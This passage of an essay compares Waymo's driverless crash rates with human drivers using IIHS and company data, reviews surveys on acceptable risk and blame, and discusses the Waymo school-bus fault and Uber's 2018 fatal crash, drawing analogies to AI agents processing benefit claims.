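Adkins was responding to the newest independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers, *Rise of the machines*, which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American insurers. Comparing reported crashes directly would have been unfair to the cars, because their operators had to report trivial bumps to the government, while people fail to report around half of all crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

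Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes causing injury was 81% lower. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there. Weighting each city's human rate by the miles Waymo drove there gives an overall reduction of about 67%.

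Waymo's own published comparison covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It reports about 180 crashes causing injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo counts any alleged injury, and raises the human rate to allow for unreported injuries and for the busier streets where its cars drive. As a result, the injury rates for both its cars and human drivers are more than twice as high as in the IIHS study. Both methods still give a reduction of just over 80%, so the way of counting is unlikely to explain the result.

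Nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That can't fully explain why there were fewer injuries, since Waymo reports an equally large fall in crashes that set off an airbag. Neither comparison yet provides much evidence about deaths, which is a more serious gap. The human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about one in the 50 million miles Waymo drove, with a one in three chance of having none. Waymo had none, and says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates.

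The figures give little sign that any group's risk has risen. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of crashes with cyclists 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anything from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high. With data from far more miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists and 93% fewer that injure pedestrians. But the mix of victims has probably changed. Injuries in crashes at junctions have almost disappeared, while injuries in rear-end collisions have fallen by only about half. Rear-end collisions now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

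Even so, the comparison is with people as they actually drive, including drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer crashes than people doesn't make a driverless car "safe", and that asking how well a human could drive is equally legitimate. Waymo agrees that its crash figures don't establish whether its cars are safe enough, and relies on a separate review before it releases new software. Some of its tests compare the cars with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. For the benefits agency, a similar standard would be a caseworker with plenty of time and all the documents.

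Crash rates per mile also can't show whether a trip was worth adding to the traffic. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and a taxi ride that replaces no driving adds some risk, however safe the car is. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would do net harm if they drove more than about five and a half miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. The margin is generous, but whether the cars stay within it depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. Waymo answers that its cars would have to increase total driving by over 80% before they caused more crashes overall, which it thinks unrealistic, but this is the wrong calculation.

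Waymo's managers expect one of their cars to be involved in a death eventually. At a conference in October 2025, a journalist asked the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death that a robot might have caused. She thought it would, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Inside the company, she said, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'" She also said that society should hold companies to a high safety standard, and that companies that hide their records haven't earned the right to operate.

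It is better for a company to say openly that it expects a death than to treat the first one as a surprise. But whether society will accept a death is a question about public opinion. The victim's family would want to know whether the company could reasonably have prevented it, and they couldn't learn that from an 82% reduction in injuries.

### How safe people say the cars should be

Many people will accept driverless cars only if they are much safer than human drivers. For "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some judged driverless cars and others judged ordinary ones. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

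By Waymo's figures, its cars are five to six times as safe as human drivers for crashes that cause injury. By the IIHS figures, they are about three times as safe for crashes of all kinds. So whether they meet the lower standard depends on which crashes you count, and they are far from meeting the higher one.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan looked for the causes of such demands in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 people. They blame two familiar biases. People trust algorithms less than they trust humans, and most people think they drive more safely than average. Someone who believes she is safer than 80% of drivers will see no reason to switch to a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the typical driver.

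Most people could be right to think they drive more safely than average. Suppose one driver in ten crashes ten times as often as each of the others. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the other nine, so nine drivers in ten are safer than average. A self-driving car that crashed a third less often than the average driver would still crash more often than they do. They would be right not to want to ride in one, though wrong to want such cars banned, since the cars would protect them from the tenth driver.

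A large margin also makes sense when the evidence is new. If a company with a few million miles of driving says its self-driving cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they could easily be 10% less safe. This reason weakens as the cars drive more miles. Someone who in 2019 wanted the cars to be five times as safe as human drivers, because nobody knew how they would perform, should probably ask for a smaller margin now.

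People may also demand more of driverless cars than fewer crashes. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, found that people care about how severe a collision would be as well as how probable it is. They also strongly wanted driverless cars to recognise when they had hit something and to behave properly afterwards, and said they would pay for the equipment. This preference is hardly a bias, given that in 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path.

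Krügel also reports philosophers' doubts about relying on such surveys. Most participants have never used a driverless car, and their preferences might be prejudiced or change with experience. A survey records which option people prefer but doesn't test their reasons, so it can't by itself show that a company owes the public a fivefold improvement.

### Blaming the driver or the machine

Experiments on blame have produced mixed results. In "Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a car with both a human and an automated driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

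In four experiments reported in "Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation" (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that 1,045 participants judged a crash more severely when the automated system caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. Participants also blamed the system and its makers more, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Part of the difference came from the stronger negative feelings that the automated system's crash aroused.

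The extra compensation looks like a bias, because a broken leg hurts as much whoever was driving. Blaming the makers more is easier to defend, because engineers have months to find and test for a fault, while a tired driver makes a mistake in a second or two. But their blame should depend on what they knew and did, and it would be unfair to blame them more for a fault that no reasonable testing would have found.

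When a human and an AI agent both fail, people tend to blame the human, which is worrying because the blame can be misplaced. If an agency has a clerk approve the agents' stops and gives the clerk ten seconds for each, people may blame the clerk for mistakes that come mainly from the threshold for stopping.

### Repeated faults and errors that someone could have tuned away

A caseworker with a bad habit affects only that caseworker's claims. Suppose a misreading of wage slips wrongly stops the claims of one honest claimant in 1,000. If one of 400 caseworkers makes this mistake, that caseworker will stop the claims of two or three honest people a year. If the AI agents make it, they will stop the claims of 980, because they handle all the claims. However, the agency can correct all the agents at once, while it would have to find and retrain each caseworker who had the same habit.

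Waymo has had a fault of this kind. In October 2025, as the Independent mentions, federal officials began investigating reports that its cars weren't stopping for school buses. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. The company issued a software recall in December. A low overall crash rate didn't answer the school district's complaint, which was about one known mistake that the cars kept making around children. Waymo's published totals also combine many versions of its software, so a good record over 271 million miles can't rule out a new fault in the latest update.

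Machines' errors are also easier to reduce. The agency chose its caseworkers' error rate too, in the sense that it could have made them more accurate by giving them more time. Each handles 2,500 claims a year, which leaves less than 40 minutes per claim. But doubling the number of caseworkers would cost £16 million a year, while moving from Setting A to Setting B only requires changing a number and accepting that 4,000 more fraudulent claims will be paid. Under Hand's test, that makes the agents' errors harder to excuse.

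An error that tuning could remove is not always a fault, because removing it may cause others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote the observation that every possible position for a car's fuel tank causes some accidents and prevents others. A car that brakes at the slightest sign of danger will hit fewer pedestrians, but other drivers will rear-end it more often. The company has to show that it struck a reasonable balance.

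Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good reason to release the cars before they are perfect, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place, because a company can release its cars and also fix the fault.

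The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows why the balance between false alarms and missed dangers needs its own defence. In March 2018 one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, because it was worried about false alarms. The company relied on the safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone.

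Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was plainly at fault, but so were the people who had accepted later braking to reduce false alarms and then relied on someone to stay alert while watching a car drive itself for hours. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and improved how the software recognised pedestrians. When the company replayed the sensor data through the revised software, it found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Even if Uber's cars had been safer than human drivers on average, that would not have explained why the company had left the delay in.
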